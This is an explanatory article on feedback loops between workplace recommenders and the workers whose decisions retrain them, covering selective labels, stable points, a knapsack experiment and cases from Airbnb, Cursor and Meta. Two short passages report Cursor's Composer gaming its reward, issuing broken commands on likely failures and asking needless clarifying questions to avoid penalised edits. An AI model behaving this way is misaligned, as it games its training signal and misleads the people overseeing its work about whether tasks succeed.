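# Feedback loops between recommender systems and the workers who act on them

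## How advice and the people who follow it shape each other

A workplace recommender is a computer system that suggests a decision or an action to a worker, who may accept, edit or reject the suggestion. Support agents receive draft replies to customers, radiologists see a mark on a scan where something may be wrong, and programmers see suggestions for their next few lines of code. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls this kind of AI assistive, and contrasts it with autonomous AI, such as a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. Its glossary places the two on a spectrum, which is sensible because a recommender whose users accept every suggestion is effectively autonomous.

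In many workplaces, workers also influence the system. The employer records their decisions, developers train the next version on those records, and the new version advises the same workers. In this *loop*, advice changes workers' decisions, and those decisions or their outcomes change later advice. The loop can steadily improve a system, because experienced workers correct its mistakes during their ordinary work. It can also fill the records with the system's own errors when workers have stopped checking the advice they approve.

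### One claim, then a thousand

In an invented example, an insurance office either pays each claim or sends it to an investigator. The recommender suggests investigating a claim for a burst pipe because the policy is only three weeks old. The handler sees from the file that the customer has been with the company for years and took out the new policy when moving house, so the handler pays. Nobody looks at the claim again, but the office's database keeps its details, the suggestion and the handler's decision. Some months later the developers retrain the system on that database, which makes it slightly more likely to suggest payment when another long-standing customer with a new policy reports a burst pipe.

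That is progress only if the claim was sound, and the database doesn't record whether it was. This missing fact is the *ground truth*, the correct answer regardless of what the worker or the system said. An investigator would have found it out, but the office has paid the claim and probably never will. Researchers call data of this sort *selective labels* because an outcome is visible only for cases that received a particular decision. If the claim was fraudulent, retraining has made the system more lenient towards a type of fraud, and the stored record is the same as it would be if the handler had been right.

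In a typical week, the advice is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims. Handlers depart from it 80 times, so *adherence*, the share of suggestions that workers follow, is 92%. Of these 80 *overrides*, 45 are right. Because there are only two possible decisions, an override is right exactly when the advice is wrong, so a small table can summarize the week's results.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
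|---|---|---|---|
| Handler follows the advice | 865 | 55 | 920 |
| Handler overrides it | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Handlers make the right decision on 910 claims a week, following good advice on 865 and correcting bad advice on 45. They also wrongly override good advice on 35 claims, so they get ten more claims right each week than the advice alone would.

A real office could fill in the two middle columns only by checking claims independently. Managers see the 920 and the 80, and they may mistake the first number for a measure of the system's accuracy. A developer who tested the system against the handlers' decisions would report 92% accuracy for advice that is right 90% of the time. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the same mistake in a healthcare company that trains a diagnostic model on all its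 doctors' diagnoses, good and bad, and then judges the model by how well it matches them.

The table also does not include *unaided performance*, which is how well the handlers would do without the recommender. If they would get 930 claims right on their own, the recommender is causing the office to make 20 fewer correct decisions a week, but the table would not show it.

### Two loops in daily use

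Airbnb built a loop of this kind for customer support. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 agents answered US customers through a messaging channel, with replies due within hours. For each message, the system searched the company's guides, policies and past cases, and a language model drafted two replies. The agent marked which draft was better and by how much, recorded whether they had adopted it and why, and scored the documents it was based on. The agent also flagged anything the search had missed, including unwritten practices. Human experts and a second language model then compared these marks with what the agent had sent the customer.

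An automatic filter removed 14.3% of the examples before the company retrained its search models and 34.5% before it retrained the model that writes replies. The retrained models had to pass a round of tests before the agents used them. Updates took weeks, down from three months when staff annotated logs after the fact. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day without falling behind colleagues who annotated none, and the pilot gathered more than 5,000 cases.

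The share of relevant documents that the search placed among its top 75 results rose from 0.634 to 0.708, compared with 0.670 after retraining on the older kind of annotation. Adoption of the drafts rose by 4.5%, but adoption can rise because drafts improve or because agents get used to accepting them. The correctness of replies also rose, from 0.851 to 0.882, which suggests that the drafts improved, though agents judged correctness too. All four kinds of annotation record what an agent thought, not whether the customer's problem was solved.

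Programming tools run the loop much faster. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company rewards the model for each suggestion a programmer accepts and penalises it for each one rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. The method produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. This loop has almost no separate outcome stage, because the programmer's keystroke serves as the decision, the record and the reward, regardless of whether the code later worked.

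### What passes in each direction

A system can learn from workers' acceptances and corrections, and from the outcomes of their decisions. Corrections are most informative when the worker knows something the system does not, such as the unwritten practices that Airbnb's agents flagged. But retraining copies workers' mistakes along with their insights. In the claims office, the system would learn something false from 35 of the week's 80 overrides.

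Feedback may also reward behavior that nobody wanted. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The company believes that real users, who want their work done, expose such cheating sooner than a simulated test would. That seems right where users notice the failure within the hour, but it is less reassuring for a claims office, where a wrongly paid claim may never be discovered.

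Workers also learn from the system. A handler who checks invoices the recommender has flagged from one repair firm, and finds them inflated, learns something new about that firm. Designers can aim for this kind of learning. In AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, researchers at Harvard argue that a system can learn when and how to offer help in ways that both raise accuracy and support people's skills.

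The harmful changes in workers have separate names and call for different remedies. *Automation bias* means following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The 55 cases in which handlers followed wrong suggestions are examples, although handlers working alone would have got some of those claims wrong too. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, typically after it has long been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, links it to conditions in which other tasks compete for the worker's attention. *Deskilling* is a fall in the unaided performance of someone who once had the skill, so a recruit who has only ever worked with the recommender may lack the skill but has not been deskilled. *Dependence* is being unable or unwilling to do the task without the recommender.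 A worker who keeps every skill can still become dependent by losing the confidence or patience to work without help.

Advice influences handlers' decisions, and those decisions train the next version of the system, but the database does not distinguish a suggestion that a handler weighed and accepted from one that a handler accepted unread. Suppose that after a good year the claims handlers stop overriding the advice. Right decisions fall from 910 to 900, but adherence rises to 100%, which looks like success to a manager. Every stored decision now matches the advice, so a new version that learns those decisions perfectly will give the same advice and also be right on 900. The office has reached a *stable point*, a level of performance at which further retraining on workers' decisions changes nothing. Sühr and colleagues show mathematically that a loop can settle at such a point short of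 the best available answer, and that a firm that never measures the ground truth cannot know whether this has happened.

### Films, shopping and the study of coevolution

Most research on recommenders concerns films, music, shopping and social media, and its results apply only in part to the workplace. Someone choosing a film is the best authority on what they wanted to watch, so their choice is close to what the system is trying to predict. A claims handler's decision to pay is only evidence about whether the claim was sound. The handler also has training and a duty to use it. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) gives the example of a judge, who can look critically at a sentence proposed by software, whereas members of the public often do not see themselves as decision-makers. US law builds on this expectation in medicine. According to wording quoted by the law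 firm Hooper Lundy, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Unlike a viewer who picks a bad film, a handler who wrongly disputes a claim leaves someone else, the customer, to bear the consequences.

The general idea comes from the consumer research. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, define coevolution as a process in which "humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other", and propose it as a new field between AI and complexity science. People have always taken advice from librarians and friends, but Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders are now pervasive and persuasive, record every suggestion and response, retrain quickly, and link enormous numbers of people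 and products. They concentrate on the largest online platforms because these steer so many people at once. Diagnostic tools and tutoring systems mostly advise one person at a time and do not yet have that reach, but the researchers expect the same loop to appear in them as they grow.

In a simulation by Ensign and colleagues, a system sends police officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crimes where they patrol, their reports go back into the system, and it sends them to the same districts again. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical record. This happens even if every officer goes where the system sends them and accurately reports what they find.

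Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that little has been measured. The usual datasets contain people's choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and outsiders do not know how often a platform retrains its recommender. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), from the same line of research, describes results in the field as often contradictory because studies use different data and methods, and calls for measurements at every retraining. The field lacks a record, for each turn of the loop, of what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the developers retrained it on those reactions. A platform's outside critics can rarely get such a record, but an employer that runs its own recommender can keep one. It should start on the first day, since nobody can reconstruct the suggestions afterwards from a file of final decisions.

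### Systems that stay the same while their users change

Some recommenders do not retrain on data from their users. The FDA's glossary distinguishes locked models from those that keep learning, which may produce a different output for the same input after an update. A locked model's advice still changes workers, who may learn from it or stop checking it, but their actions do not change the advice unless the employer later buys a new model trained on records of their work.

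Most medical systems seem to be of the locked kind. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the US market in December 2024 as unable to adapt over time. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists updates they may make without a new application. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for such plans among the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had one. This is a rough guide to how many devices adapt, because a device without a plan can still change through a new application, and a device with one doesn't necessarily learn from its users. Still, if a hospital installs a diagnostic aid today, its doctors will probably change faster than the software.

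Many field studies follow workers who use a fixed system. They can show whether the workers become more accurate, more trusting or less skilled, but not what would happen if the developers then retrained the system on the workers' decisions. A study like Airbnb's measures the quality of the annotations and the models, but not what the agents could do without the models. Retraining can also make what workers have learnt about the system out of date. A claims handler who knows that the advice is poor on water damage will check those claims carefully. If the next version is good on water damage but poor on theft, that habit will waste time and catch few errors.

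European law draws a similar line between the two kinds of system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which it calls "feedback loops". The duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. This rule does not cover a fixed system whose users have grown complacent. That case is covered by the provision on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", especially where the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.

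## Working out whether repeated retraining will improve decisions

A firm that retrains its recommender on workers' decisions would like to know before launch how good those decisions will eventually be. Sühr and colleagues built a small mathematical model that reduces the problem to one relationship a firm can measure, between the quality of the advice workers receive and the quality of the decisions they then make.

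### From one release to the next

In each period of the model, the firm releases a system, workers see its suggestions and make their decisions, and the firm trains the next system to reproduce those decisions as closely as possible. It uses the workers' decisions because establishing the correct answer for every case would cost too much. Sühr and colleagues also score how close each decision comes to the correct answer, but the firm cannot see this score. They call it utility, though "quality" is plainer. In the claims office, it would be the share of claims that handlers decide correctly.

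The *collaborative characteristic function* maps the quality of the system's advice to the average quality of the decisions that workers make with it. On a graph with advice quality on the horizontal axis and decision quality on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the 45-degree line. Workers' decisions are better than the advice where the curve runs above this line and worse where it runs below.

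Sühr and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that each new system copies the assisted decisions perfectly, so its quality equals theirs. If a system scores 70% and workers using it reach 80%, the next system scores 80%. If workers using that system reach 85%, the one after it scores 85%. The process stops at a stable point, where the curve meets the 45-degree line and workers' decisions are, on average, as good as the system's advice.

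If the curve never dips below the line, quality cannot fall from one release to the next. The loop then reaches a stable point after a finite number of releases, because quality has a ceiling and the model includes a smallest change that counts. If the curve never rises above the line, the same argument applies in reverse, and the loop declines until it reaches a stable point. In either case, the stable point may not be a good one. A loop can improve for several releases and still settle at a mediocre level, and if the curve crosses the line several times, there are several points where the loop could settle.

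### Where the idea comes from

Sühr and colleagues adapted the theory in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, it fits a new one to data that the old one helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that results from its own use, so retraining would return the same model.

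Repeated retraining can settle on a stable model that doesn't have the lowest possible error. In one example, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on a visible clue, with strength μ, and partly on the prediction itself, with strength ε. If the current model gives the clue a weight of θ, retraining changes the weight to μ + εθ. Repeated retraining therefore settles at μ/(1 − ε), whereas the weight with the lowest error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With both strengths at 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25 and the best weight is 0.33. No model fits the data produced under the stable model better than the stable model does, but a model that gave the clue more weight would have made the coin easier to predict.

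Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, given some technical conditions on how the modeller measures error. They also give an example in which it never settles, because a prediction of one half or more makes the outcome 0 and a lower prediction makes it 1, so each retrained model predicts the opposite of the last.

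Sühr and colleagues changed the setup by keeping the ground truth fixed and letting only the workers' decisions vary. For example, software may change the diagnosis a doctor writes down, but not the disease the patient has. A fixed ground truth makes it possible to rank stable points by quality. When the advice alters the outcome itself, repeated updates can make performance worse, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020).

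### A curve that is a straight line

The simplest curve is a straight line, f(u) = a + bu, where u is the quality of the advice and f(u) is the quality of the assisted decisions. Each extra point of advice quality raises decision quality by b points. At a stable point u = a + bu, so u = a/(1 − b). This is the coin example again, with a in place of μ and b in place of ε. If b is between 0 and 1, each retraining multiplies the remaining gap to the stable point by b, so one retraining closes four fifths of the gap when b = 0.2 but only a tenth when b = 0.9.

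In the typical week at the claims office, handlers corrected 45 of the 100 wrong suggestions and wrongly overrode 35 of the 900 right ones. If these rates, 45% and 3.9%, stay the same whatever the quality of the advice, the share of right decisions is 0.45(1 − u) + 0.961u, or 0.45 + 0.511u, where u is the share of suggestions that are right. The stable point is 0.45/0.489, or 92.0%. If the first system's advice is right 90% of the time, the next three systems would be right 91.0%, 91.5% and 91.8% of the time.

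Every release would improve on the last, but the office would still end up worse off with the recommender than without it if its handlers could reach 93% unaided.

By the same arithmetic, good advice is hard to improve. Handlers raise its quality only if the rate at which they correct wrong suggestions, divided by the rate at which they spoil right ones, exceeds u/(1 − u), where u is the share of suggestions that are right. When 90% are right, handlers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to spoil a right one. When 99% are right, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Handlers whose care and skill stay the same will therefore stop improving the advice once the system is good enough.

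### A curve with two places to settle

A straight line with a slope other than 1 has only one stable point, but a curve can have more. In an invented example, workers do badly with poor advice because they spend their time trying to make sense of it. Once most suggestions are sound, the wrong ones stand out and workers catch them. The values below, joined by straight segments, form such a curve.

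| Quality of the advice | Quality of assisted decisions | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | Rises |
| 60% | 60% | Stable |
| 70% | 67% | Falls |
| 75% | 75% | Stable, but only if exact |
| 80% | 83% | Rises |
| 90% | 90% | Stable |
| 100% | 92% | Falls |

The points at 60% and 90% are stable, since a system that starts a little above or below either one moves back towards it. The point at 75% is unstable, because the curve is steeper than the 45-degree line there and each retraining moves the system further from 75%. Two first releases that are four points apart can therefore end up thirty points apart. One that starts at 73% falls to 71.8%, 69.9%, 66.9% and 64.8% on the way to 60%, while one that starts at 77% rises to 78.2%, 80.1%, 83.1% and 85.2% on the way to 90%.

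A firm at 60% on this curve would stay there however many times it retrained. To improve, it would have to release a system above 75%, perhaps by training one on cases with verified answers, or change how its people work so that the whole curve moves. Nobody seems to have measured a curve of this shape in a workplace, but a firm that has tested its workers with only one system cannot rule one out.

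### The knapsack experiment

To measure part of a real curve, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, because they could compute the right answer but most people could not easily find it. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection within a weight limit. An answer's score was its value as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

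The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK through the online study platform Prolific. After excluding people who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, they analysed data from 1,289. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggested packing from one of six systems, whose suggestions ranged in average quality from 72% to 92%.

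People working alone scored 90.9%. Those with the worst system scored 89.4% and those with the best scored 92.6%, so advice that was 20 points better raised final scores by about three points. Participants improved on the worst system's suggestions by more than 17 points, which mostly means they solved the problem themselves. They improved on the best system's suggestions by half a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore treat 92% as a stable point.

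The evidence that poor advice did harm is mixed. People did 1.5 points worse with the worst system than with no system, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.147). But in a regression that controlled for the time people spent on each problem, the difference was 1.3 points and statistically significant.

Bonuses made no difference to scores. Groups offered no bonus, 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70% all scored between 88.6% and 90.0%. The researchers varied the bonus only for people working without advice, and average pay was already above the UK minimum wage. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a bonus would make people use a recommender more carefully.

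Participants also submitted answers worse than the advice, although the screen showed the value of both their own packing and the suggested one. As the systems improved, people followed the advice more often, but when they departed from it, their answer was more likely to be worse than the suggestion. Choosing the packing with the higher value each time would have raised the whole curve and its stable point. An employer can automate this choice wherever software can compare two answers, such as the costs of two delivery routes, but a claims office has no such number to compare.

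Whether retraining has room to improve decisions also depends on how performance is measured. When Sühr and colleagues counted only perfect packings, people working alone succeeded about 20% of the time, and participants improved significantly on all six systems, including the best. By that measure, further retraining would still have had room to raise performance.

### Projecting the loop forward

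A straight line through the worst and best systems has a slope of 3.2/20, or 0.16. An equal-weight fit to all six regression estimates gives a slope of about 0.18, so using only the two end points does not change the slope much. The line through the end points is f(u) = 77.9 + 0.16u, and its stable point is 92.7%. If each new system copied the assisted answers perfectly, a firm that launched the worst system would see the following.

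| Release | Quality of the advice | Quality of assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

Nearly all of the system's improvement comes from the first retraining, because the first set of assisted answers is already close to what people can do alone. A firm that launched the best system and never retrained it would reach 92.6% immediately. On these figures, retraining makes up for a bad first release but adds almost nothing to a good one.

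The projected stable point is also imprecise. The half-point gain with the best system has a p-value of 0.46, which implies a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. With the slope held fixed, the stable point could lie between roughly 91% and 94%. The lower end is about what people scored without advice.

### Reasons to doubt the projection

The experiment did not include a loop. To limit costs, Sühr and colleagues trained all six systems on perfectly solved problems and retrained none of them on participants' answers. They checked afterwards that systems trained on those answers would span a wide range of quality, but they say such systems would probably not follow the same path.

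One reason is that two systems with the same score can make different mistakes. In the claims office, a perfect copy of the handlers' decisions would avoid the 45 errors they corrected, but it would keep the 55 they missed and add the 35 they introduced. Handlers will probably be worse at catching the kinds of errors they make themselves, so the 45% correction rate should fall after retraining, and the stable point should fall with it. A curve that a firm measures with systems trained in some other way is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

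The other large assumption is that each new system perfectly copies the decisions it learned from. Suppose it instead scores k points below them. If the relationship is a straight line with slope b, the quality of assisted decisions at the stable point falls by bk/(1 − b), so training errors matter more when workers rely more on the system. A two-point copying loss lowers quality by only 0.4 points with the knapsack slope, because people rely so little on the advice, but by 2.1 points with the claims office's slope of 0.511.

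A model trained on people's judgements can also be more accurate than they are while exaggerating their bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers was 66% accurate, compared with 63% for the people, but it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The researchers traced the exaggeration to noise in the labels. When they trained the network on almost perfect labels with the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias exactly, but when the labels were random apart from that bias, it answered "sad" every time.

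A new group then worked with the biased network, giving their own answer to each set before they saw the network's. They showed no overall bias at first, but by the last block of trials they were answering "sad" 61% of the time. This completed one cycle of a feedback loop, from people to a system and back to other people. A firm that tracked only average accuracy would have approved the network, so firms should also check whether errors lean in one direction, such as towards refusing a particular type of customer.

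The curve can also change. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback after each conversation adjusted their reliance on an assistant's advice over successive trials. In a second experiment without feedback, reliance showed no systematic change. A pilot in which workers learn the right answers may therefore produce a better curve than daily work in which they never do.

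Other tasks give quite different curves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, by a medium-sized effect (0.46 standard deviations). Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. This suggests that the curve tends to lie above the 45-degree line when a system is weaker than its users and below it when the system is stronger. The evidence is indirect because it compares different experiments, not different systems within one workplace.

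The effect of retraining a recommender on workers' decisions can differ greatly between tasks. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people did two tasks with advice from systems that were each 73% accurate. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the advice, so a system that copied their advised decisions perfectly would score 90%. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the advice, so a perfect copy of their advised decisions would be less accurate than the original system. A firm whose recommender outperforms its workers even when they have its advice should expect retraining on their decisions to make it worse, even if the advice helps them a great deal.

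### Loops that ran for several rounds

Some of the clearest published cases of repeated retraining come from image labelling. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes how Meta built a system that outlines objects in pictures. Professional annotators clicked on an object, the system proposed an outline, and the annotators refined it. Meta retrained the system six times on this work. The average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14, and the average number of outlines per image rose from 20 to 44. Meta also enlarged the model during this stage, so the gains did not come only from the annotators' corrections. In the next stage, the system filled in the easy objects, annotators added the ones it had missed, and Meta retrained it five more times. The average time per outline went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder.

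These figures measure speed, which can also increase when workers approve outlines without looking. *SAM 2* (2024), which extended the method to video, included a better check. The developers retrained the system twice during one phase, and annotation time eventually fell from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame. They also compared these outlines with those from an earlier, slower phase, in which annotators worked on every frame separately with the older image system and manual editing tools. An employer can make a stricter check of the same kind by keeping a set of careful decisions that people made without any system.

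Even reported time savings need careful interpretation. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review of such systems, examined a headline comparison of 34 seconds with assistance with 108 seconds without it. The developers had measured the 34 seconds but estimated the 108 from an older project, and they had not timed the same people using both methods.

Programming tools have gone through many more rounds of retraining. Jackson and colleagues tested retrained versions of Cursor's Composer against the existing one and found that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. In one round, however, the system began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its rate of editing dropped sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Here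 too, the evidence shows how users reacted, not whether the code was correct. Zhao and colleagues compared retrained models with a baseline at Airbnb but did not report how quality changed over successive releases. They did find that mixing older annotations with new ones gave better search results than training on new ones alone, whereas the simple model learns only from the latest period.

Several rounds of human correction can leave a system no better without the people involved being able to tell. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 participants wrote instructions for a language model that labelled data. Over four rounds, they reviewed a sample of its labels and revised the instructions without seeing the correct labels. Accuracy rose for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. It rose for six of the ten who reviewed 50 examples per round, and for three of the ten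 who reviewed ten. The participants rewrote instructions rather than supplying training data, so the study resembles the workplace feedback loop but does not reproduce it.

None of these projects tracked the true accuracy of assisted workplace decisions through several rounds of retraining. Sühr and colleagues therefore offer a good way to organise a forecast, but not evidence that repeated retraining will improve decisions in a particular loop.

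### What to estimate before launch

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a system from the effect of retraining it, and a firm should estimate both. If the claims handlers would score 93% unaided, deployment lowers their score to 91% and the first retraining raises it to 91.5%. Managers who compared each release only with the previous one would see steady progress and not realize that they should have switched the system off.

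The firm first needs a set of cases with verified answers. An insurer could have investigators check a random sample of claims, whatever the handler decides, because checking only suspicious claims would reproduce the problem of selective labels. It can then randomly assign handlers to work on such claims without advice, with the candidate system, or with a noticeably weaker or stronger one. The weaker system can be an earlier version, and the firm can imitate a stronger one by replacing some of the candidate's wrong suggestions with the verified answers. Testing three levels of quality is much better than testing two, because two points always fit a straight line and so cannot show whether the relationship between system quality and decision quality is curved.

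To learn only whether the curve is above or below the 45-degree line at the current quality, the insurer could check the week's 80 overrides instead of all 1,000 claims, because the handlers' decisions differ from the advice only in the overrides. If 45 overrides were right and 35 were wrong, the handlers got 10 more claims right than they would have by following the advice, a gain of one percentage point.

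But one week would not be enough. With 80 overrides, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so the handlers might really be making the advice worse. Reducing the margin to one point takes about three weeks, or 250 checked overrides, and longer if a few handlers account for most of the overrides. To measure how accurate the advice is and how many errors handlers miss, the firm also needs to check a random sample of the claims on which they followed the advice.

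The firm should then retrain the candidate once on the pilot's assisted decisions, score the new version on verified cases that neither version has seen, and give it to the handlers for a second trial. The score shows how much better or worse the model gets by copying those decisions, and the trial shows whether handlers can still catch the remaining errors. If the second trial's result falls well below the curve from the first, the projected stable point was too high.

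Before acting on the projection, a firm needs to compare it with the alternatives: using no recommender, keeping the same system without retraining, letting the system's recommendations take effect without a worker where law and safety allow it, and retraining only on verified answers. Based on the knapsack figures, a firm with the 92% system would gain only about a tenth of a percentage point by retraining on its workers' answers, so it would do better to keep the system as it is and spend the money on checking cases.

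## Choosing what to learn from workers' acceptances and corrections

Few employers can afford to check every case independently, so most retrain their recommenders on records of what workers did, such as clicking on a suggestion, rewriting a sentence or typing a reason. Developers turn these records into *labels*, the answers that they train the next system to reproduce. A label's reliability depends on how the worker arrived at it, and especially on whether the worker had already seen the system's suggestion.

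| Signal | Extra cost to the worker | What it records | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to accept or reject | Almost none | Whether the suggestion seemed good enough at that moment | Hurry, habit and screen layout all affect it |
| Edits to a suggestion | None | How much of the suggestion the worker kept | Changes of taste look like errors, and unnoticed errors look like approval |
| Override with a reason | Seconds to minutes | Why the worker claims to have disagreed | Workers pick the quickest reason, or avoid overriding |
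| Label made after seeing the suggestion | Time to review the case | Whether the worker objects to the suggestion | Labels move towards the suggestion |
| Blind label, made before seeing it | Time to do the case from scratch | The worker's independent judgement | The worker may be wrong too |

### Agreement is not accuracy

In a typical week at the claims office, handlers override the advice 80 times, so it matches 92% of their decisions, although it is right on only 90% of claims. Suppose that in a quieter week the advice is just as accurate, but handlers override it only 10 times and are right to do so each time.

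| Out of 1,000 claims | Typical week | Quieter week |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 900 | 900 |
| Handler's decision matches the advice | 920 | 990 |
| Handler's decision is right | 910 | 910 |
| Handler corrects wrong advice | 45 | 10 |
| Handler overrides right advice | 35 | 0 |

Agreement has risen to 99%, but neither the advice nor the handlers' decisions have improved. A manager who compared two versions of the system by their agreement rates would learn only how often handlers objected to each.

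Each week also leaves 90 wrong decisions in the database. In the typical week, 55 repeat the system's errors and 35 are the handlers' own. In the quieter week, all 90 repeat the system's errors. The quieter week's corrections are more reliable, but developers have only 10 to learn from, compared with 45 good ones mixed with 35 bad ones in the typical week.

Some medical systems record little more than whether users agree with them. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists could only agree or disagree with the system's output. The researchers treated the result as a preliminary agreement rate and tested diagnostic accuracy separately whenever the developer changed the model's architecture.

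### Clicks, edits and replies

Developers can collect clicks without extra effort and train on them directly. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward for Cursor's Tab with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. By choosing these numbers, the developers have decided that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones.

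As a result, the number of suggestions fell by 21% and the accept rate rose by 28%. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to reject, which saves them attention.

Developers can learn more by looking at what happens after a worker accepts a suggestion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model for the suggestions that Microsoft's coding assistant shows as people type. Programmers accepted about as many suggestions from it as from the two models it replaced (the 2.9% rise could easily be chance). Thirty seconds later, however, 13% less accepted text remained in their code, a drop that a team counting only acceptances would have missed. Measuring retained text also introduces a bias towards long suggestions, because it counts characters.

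The interface also affects how often workers dismiss suggestions. Gong and colleagues changed an editor so that suggestions workers had ignored no longer reappeared in a different form, and dismissals fell by 22.4% with no change to the model. If the developers had trained the model on the earlier dismissals, they would have penalised it for a fault in the editor.

A person's next message to an assistant often shows what they thought of its last answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for extracting these reactions from senior software engineers' conversations with a coding assistant. A language model labels a message as a rejection if the engineer says something like "no, revert it" or rewords an earlier request, and as an approval if the engineer accepts the result and adds a new requirement. It labels ambiguous messages as neutral, because the method's developers would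 rather miss a reaction than mislabel one. Even a clear approval shows only that the engineer hasn't noticed a problem yet.

### Overrides with reasons

Asking workers why they overrode a recommendation may not show which overrides to trust, because they may not give a useful reason. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides of prescribing alerts at two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of cases the doctors gave no reason, and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. They typed an explanation 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

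Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 244 of them appropriate. They judged 32 of 37 overrides appropriate for duplicate drug alerts, but only 16 of 37 for "new drug allergy" alerts. These hospitals' alerts followed fixed rules. A system that learned from every override would have learned to give fewer allergy warnings, even though the pharmacists judged most of the sampled overrides of those warnings inappropriate.

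A more specific feedback form might get better answers. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark where an error was and add a short comment without leaving their usual screen. They cared most about recurring false alarms, such as those caused by nipple shadows and heart monitor leads. The location of a recurring error is much more useful to a developer than a bare "disagree".

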